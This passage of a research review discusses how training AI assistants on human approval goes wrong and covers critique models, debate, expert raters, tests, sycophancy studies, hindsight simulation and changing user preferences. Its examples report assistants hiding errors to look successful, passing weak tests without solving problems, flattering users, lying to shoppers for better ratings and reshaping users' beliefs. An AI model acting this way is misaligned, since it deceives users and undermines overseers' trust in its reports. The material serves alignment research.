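| Tries the package and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Hiding is advantageous until her suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. Most people would consider that much suspicion of an ordinary log file unreasonable.

A user's distrust can also distort training. Lang and colleagues consider software that prints nothing when it installs successfully, unless the assistant turns on a detailed log that the user would rather not read. With the same points as before, and 1 subtracted for the long log, a quiet installation is worth 3.5 on average and one with the log is worth 3. But if she believes that silence means, nine times in ten, that the assistant never tried, she values silence at only 2. The quiet installation then looks worth −1 to her, and training favours the long log. If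 she instead thinks silence is as likely to mean success as not, she values it at 6, and the assistant does best by installing the driver and then stopping, since she may take the silence for success.

A developer who knew what the user believed when choosing could correct for those beliefs. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for what the user could see produced it in three. In the fourth, the user's choices did not contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The choices therefore cannot show which of the two outcomes is better.

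In practice, people's beliefs differ, and few people have a definite belief about everything a program might have done. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgments based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on the full record. This would catch a hidden error message if the person reading the full record understood it.

### Critiques written by a model

Checking a specific complaint about a long program is often easier than finding the mistake in the first place. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write such complaints for the people who judge code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

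The 63% figure also measures preference, and people may prefer a critique for its tone. Better evidence that the critics help is that they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Most of those tasks did not involve code, although the critics had been trained on code.

The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person to reject a good answer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. This makes sense for code, because a programmer can run it to test whether a reported bug is real. She can check in seconds whether the order-averaging function from the coding example crashes on a day without orders.

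The user with the cold has no such test. She could get a critique stating that antibiotics do not act on viruses, but it would sound as confident as the original answer, and she would have no better way to check it. A critic also cannot identify a recipe as unsuitable for a vegan guest if nobody has mentioned the guest. OpenAI trained its critics on human judgments, so their training rewards sounding right, just as it does for any other model.

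### Debate before a judge

In the debate method studied in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argue for different answers to the same question over several rounds, and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend, so a judge who could not find the flaw alone will recognise it when the opposing model points it out.

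Kenton and colleagues summarise the trials of debate, which have given mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly help human judges answer reading questions. In 2023, debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan and colleagues found a benefit when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Their judges also had a tool to check whether a quotation appeared in the text, which ruled out the kind of invented evidence that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Results were less encouraging in other tests, where the judge could see everything the debaters could.

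Those trials used debate to reach better verdicts, while Kenton and colleagues tested it as a training method on their mathematics problems. One copy of the model solved a problem, another argued that the solution was wrong, and the weaker judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems kept out of training.

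| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

The critic's effect on later training matters more than the two-point gain. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, but with one it held up for much longer. This makes it less important to stop training at the right moment, which is hard to identify without an answer key. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the added stability may come from slower training.

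Debate can also introduce errors. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. According to Kenton and colleagues, similar work by Wells and colleagues found that solutions improved while critics learned to win with spurious objections. Both studies used a model as the judge, so whether people would judge as well over a long training run remains untested.

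Debate helps little when neither side knows anything relevant that the judge doesn't, or when the disagreement is about taste. For example, two models can argue about which of two eulogies is better, but only the family knows which one sounds like the person who died.

### Expert raters

The obvious remedy is to ask people who know the subject. A doctor would reject the amoxicillin answer at once, but paid raters without medical training might not, given how often Sharma and colleagues' raters made mistakes on hard misconceptions.

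Expertise helps evaluators less when time is short. Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators, keeping 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. The programmers who passed still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. The readers who established the correct answers to the reading questions were not specialists either, but they had no time limit.

Several experts are more reliable than one. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right 94% of the time. But experts don't know what the user knows about her own situation, and on some questions, as with eBay's translations, they disagree.

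Wen and colleagues consider panels of unhurried experts too expensive for training at scale, but a developer could use a small panel to measure how often ordinary choosers approve wrong answers. If the experts found 400 wrong answers in a random sample from each version of a model, the developer could estimate the share that choosers had approved to within about five percentage points. A rise in that share from one version to the next would show that wrong answers were becoming more convincing, even if accuracy and overall approval were both improving.

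Experts are unavailable for most private conversations, which users may not want strangers to read, and for questions that nobody can yet answer.

### Tests and proofs

For some requests, a program can check the answer in place of a person. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with rewards based on the true answer. The reading model earned the reward only if it picked the right option, and the programming model only if its code passed every test. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers were much less misleading than under the original rewards. On the reading task, though, evaluators were often unsure how to judge the model's arguments, because the reward depended only on the chosen option and not on how well the model explained it.

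A test catches only the mistakes it checks for. The original programming reward was also an automatic test, but it used just the two easiest cases, and the model learned to pass simple tests without solving the problem. A badly written test can also reject a correct program and train the model not to write programs like it.

Kenton and colleagues found that rewards based on the known answer gave the best results, but they also left a larger gap between performance on training problems and on new ones than using a model as the judge did. Checking only the final answer also accepts correct results reached by faulty reasoning. In mathematics, a formal proof avoids this because software can verify every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the user asked.

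Most requests to a chatbot have no test of this kind. A medical reference can settle whether antibiotics act on viruses, but no program can determine whether the rest of the reply is clear and kind enough for someone who feels ill and hoped for a prescription. That part of the reward will still come from people's choices.

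## Approval at the moment and judgment afterwards

People often ask for advice that no test or proof can show to be good or bad, so the person who took it has to judge it, and that judgment can change over time. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother about who should look after their mother, and asks an assistant to help her write him an angry message. The assistant tells her she is right and sharpens the wording. She clicks thumbs-up and sends the message. Her brother stops answering her calls, and a month later she wishes she had waited. The following year, after talking it over with a friend, she decides that she did need to confront him, but not with insults.

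| Judgment | What she knows by then | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment of choosing | The answer, and how it makes her feel | She has to guess what will happen |
| After the consequences | What happened | Good advice can turn out badly by chance, and she never sees the alternative |
| On reflection | What happened, and what she cares about after careful thought | Few people reach such a judgment where a developer could record it |

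Votes and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings record whether users approve of a response at the moment they see it. Whether generated code survives in a project is closer to a judgment made afterwards. Waiting helps only if the consequences reveal the mistake. If someone follows useless advice for treating a cold, the cold clears up anyway, and they may never learn that the advice was useless.

### More use, less benefit

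Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company that only wants to please its users can make them worse off by treating what they do as what they want. They compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

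In their model, a person looking through posts or videos has two selves. After a tempting item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one. After any other item, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it takes the impulsive self's habits into account. The averages for a visit are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

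net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the value of an item while the reflective self is still interested, W is the value of spending the same time on something else, q is the chance after each item that the interest lasts, and p is the chance that an item is tempting. The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the time afterwards, when the person keeps going only because each item tempts her into the next.

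Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The wanted part of the visit then lasts five items on average, and each is worth 1 more than the alternative.

| Chance that an item is tempting (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 (she stops visiting) |

A company that chose p to maximise viewing would set it to 5/6, where the user gains nothing from her visits. It could instead make the items interesting for longer. With q at 0.875 and no temptation, she would also view eight items, but her net benefit would be 8 instead of 2. The company's records of visit length would be the same in both cases.

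Temptation isn't always harmful in this model. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, use and benefit can rise together up to a point. Kleinberg and his co-authors were describing feeds, and their model doesn't show how often the problem occurs with assistants, though a chatbot that ends every answer by offering another intriguing detail could plausibly cause it too.

### Being told you are right

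*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether people prefer an assistant that makes them less willing to mend a quarrel. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

| Requests | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
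| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions | – | 47% |

According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which probably means 49 percentage points. The chart for general advice labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39%, and the average difference is 48. This also appears to be in percentage points, because adding 48 points to 39% gives the 87% in the table, while a 48% relative increase would give only 58%. The 49 is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers selected them.

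They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four disputes where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised them.

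After the live chats, participants who had talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, a 25% increase. Their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour was half a point lower, a 10% fall. The imagined disputes produced larger falls of 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been affirmed.

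Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and one of the imagined disputes, they also trusted the affirming version 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Making the replies warmer or more neutral in tone did not change their effect on participants' willingness to make amends. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system, but the reply influenced them just as much.

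The experiments compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference could therefore come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Some participants may also have been right about their own conflicts, in which case an apology was not the better outcome. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so they don't know whether anyone's relationship suffered or participants later changed their minds about the advice.

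### After acting on the advice

Logs of real conversations contain a few of these later judgments. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgment with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her own values.

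A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program grouped similar cases and summarised them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

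The most common kind of severe case, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude had confirmed users' beliefs that government agencies were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle contained a moderate or severe case of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the log contained signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgment that was not their own. It stayed above average when there were signs that users had come to believe something false.

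Users who regretted their actions had often sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written. The summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them, even when they had ended relationships or lost money as a result, so they might well have reported being satisfied if surveyed a month later.

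The low ratings for regretted actions are partly circular evidence, because the classifier identified these cases by expressions of regret. They also don't show how many people regret following advice. Signs that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of the December conversations, but most people who regret sending a message have no reason to go back and tell the assistant. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

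Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models (also called reward models) would reward this behaviour. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite it. Picking the responses that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The preference model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, which may have offset the tendency seen in users' ratings.

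### Showing the rater what happens next

A developer who can't wait for the consequences can simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated outcome before they judge a conversation.

A rater who judges immediately has to predict how useful the advice will be, and the assistant can influence that prediction. If s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is the value to the user of acting on the advice in that state, the two ways of judging are:

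value in foresight = sum over s of b(s) × U(s)

value in hindsight = sum over s of P(s) × U(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the rater gives to s after reading the conversation, and P(s) is the simulator's probability for s. The simulator does not use the assistant's claims, so the assistant cannot improve its score by making them more optimistic.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shop's chatbot has information that the set lacks 8K but tells her it has it, and she is 90% sure the claim is true. She expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, so she rates the false answer above an honest one, which would have led her to buy nothing. If she learns before rating that the set lacks 8K, the purchase is worth −1 and she rates the honest answer higher.

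To test the method, Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop in which only the chatbot could see each product's features. A larger language model played the customer, asked questions and decided whether to buy. It then simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons, and others on comparisons that the simulated customer made without seeing the outcome. Satisfaction rose during training in both cases, but the real value of customers' decisions rose only with hindsight and fell below zero with immediate judgments.

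The researchers then tested two of the chatbots with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot and decided whether to buy. After participants rated the service, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
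|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. That rating correlated with the value of the decision for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other.

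The main weakness is that the simulation may be wrong. If the simulator gives the television an 80% chance of having 8K, the purchase is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and training again favours the lie. This happens whenever the simulator's estimate is above 50%. Liang and colleagues are right that the chatbot can't make the simulator's errors worse by talking, but it can learn to steer customers towards purchases that the simulator overrates.

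The human test avoided this problem because participants learned the true outcome, and a product's resolution is easy to check. A simulator judging the angry message would have to predict the brother's reaction. Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing more, so a chatbot would not have lost points in the second rating for talking them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned to discourage users in much the same way.

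The user with a cold could learn more from a good simulator than from experience, because it could show her that the cold would have lasted just as long without amoxicillin. But a developer who trusts the simulator on medical questions could use it to check the answer directly.

### Long-term satisfaction and return visits

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to look beyond short-term feedback to long-term satisfaction.

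The most direct way to measure users' later judgment is to ask them some weeks afterwards. This works reasonably well for comparing two versions of a model. If a developer randomly assigns 10,000 people to each version and nearly all of them answer, it can estimate the difference in the share satisfied to within about 1.4 percentage points. The answers are much less useful as a training reward, because someone who had 60 conversations in a month gives one verdict on all of them, which doesn't show which conversations helped.

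Return visits are easier to record, but people can return because they have become dependent. Among the heavily reliant users in Sharma and colleagues' data, some asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and some worried about reaching their message limit. A developer that measured satisfaction by visits would rate these users as its most satisfied. Visits can also fall when an assistant works well, since a user who has settled a dispute with her landlord has no reason to ask about it again.

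In the example with the two selves, the user's benefit falls from 5 towards 0 as temptation rises, but she visits just as often until she gives up altogether. Even her giving up assumes that she decides carefully whether to open the app, which is less likely once opening it has become a habit.

An experiment could separate dependence from benefit. Kleinberg and his co-authors cite studies in which people induced to stop using social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. A developer could pay a random group of willing users to go without its assistant for a month, then compare how they were doing with how everyone else was doing. This would be too slow and expensive to guide everyday training, but it could show whether return visits deserve any weight.

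### When training changes the judge

These later measures all assume that the person's standards stay the same while she uses the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the assistant can change those standards.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores the first exposure −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100, which brings the total to +100 after three exposures. A system trained to maximise the sum of Bob's approval at each moment will therefore convert him if it has more than two steps, although he would have objected at the start.

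Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will not be rewarded for helping him out of them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns.

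Relying on a user's final verdict is no safer than relying on approval at the moment. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction soothes her worries about health, because that is easier than continuing to encourage good habits. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

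Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, such as a person's preferences at the start or at each moment. Each one either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They also point out that very different cases can have the same scores. If a system got someone who disliked exercise to start, and he loved it afterwards, many people would approve of the influence. The same people might object to a different change with identical scores, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

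They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule a choice?

A company that gives less weight to users' momentary choices is deciding which of those choices to discount, and users can't easily hold it to account for that decision. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, but one could reasonably defend the impulsive self's preferences too. For example, someone who wants comfort after a terrible day, and knows that it is only comfort, isn't making a mistake.

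Researchers' own standards can also be paternalistic. In the preference-model test, when a user left a value judgment to Claude, the grader counted a direct answer as disempowering and preferred responses that refused, asked for consent or referred the user back to her own values. If a woman asks whether an assistant thinks she should forgive her brother, referring her back to her own values may feel like a refusal to help. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't inherently harmful, and that users' ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer. In Cheng and colleagues' study, a Reddit community decided who was in the wrong in the imagined disputes.

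Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes is not neutral, because the developer still decides to count a click made in anger and ignore the user's regret a month later. Through training, one person's click also affects the answers given to people who never made that choice.

Developers can also give people information and still leave the decision to them. The assistant could tell the woman how her brother might read the message, then help her send it if she still wants to. The objection is weak when a choice depends on a factual mistake, as it does for the user with the cold.

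It has more force when the disagreement is about values. In those cases, a developer can ask people in advance how they want an assistant to treat them, for example whether they want frank criticism of their plans, and let them change the setting later. This uses the person's own considered judgment instead of the company's. Alice's assistant still faces a difficult decision when she asks for fast food, because she herself told it earlier to ignore that request. A friend in that position might remind her of what she had said and then let her choose, which respects the later request but breaks the promise she had asked for.
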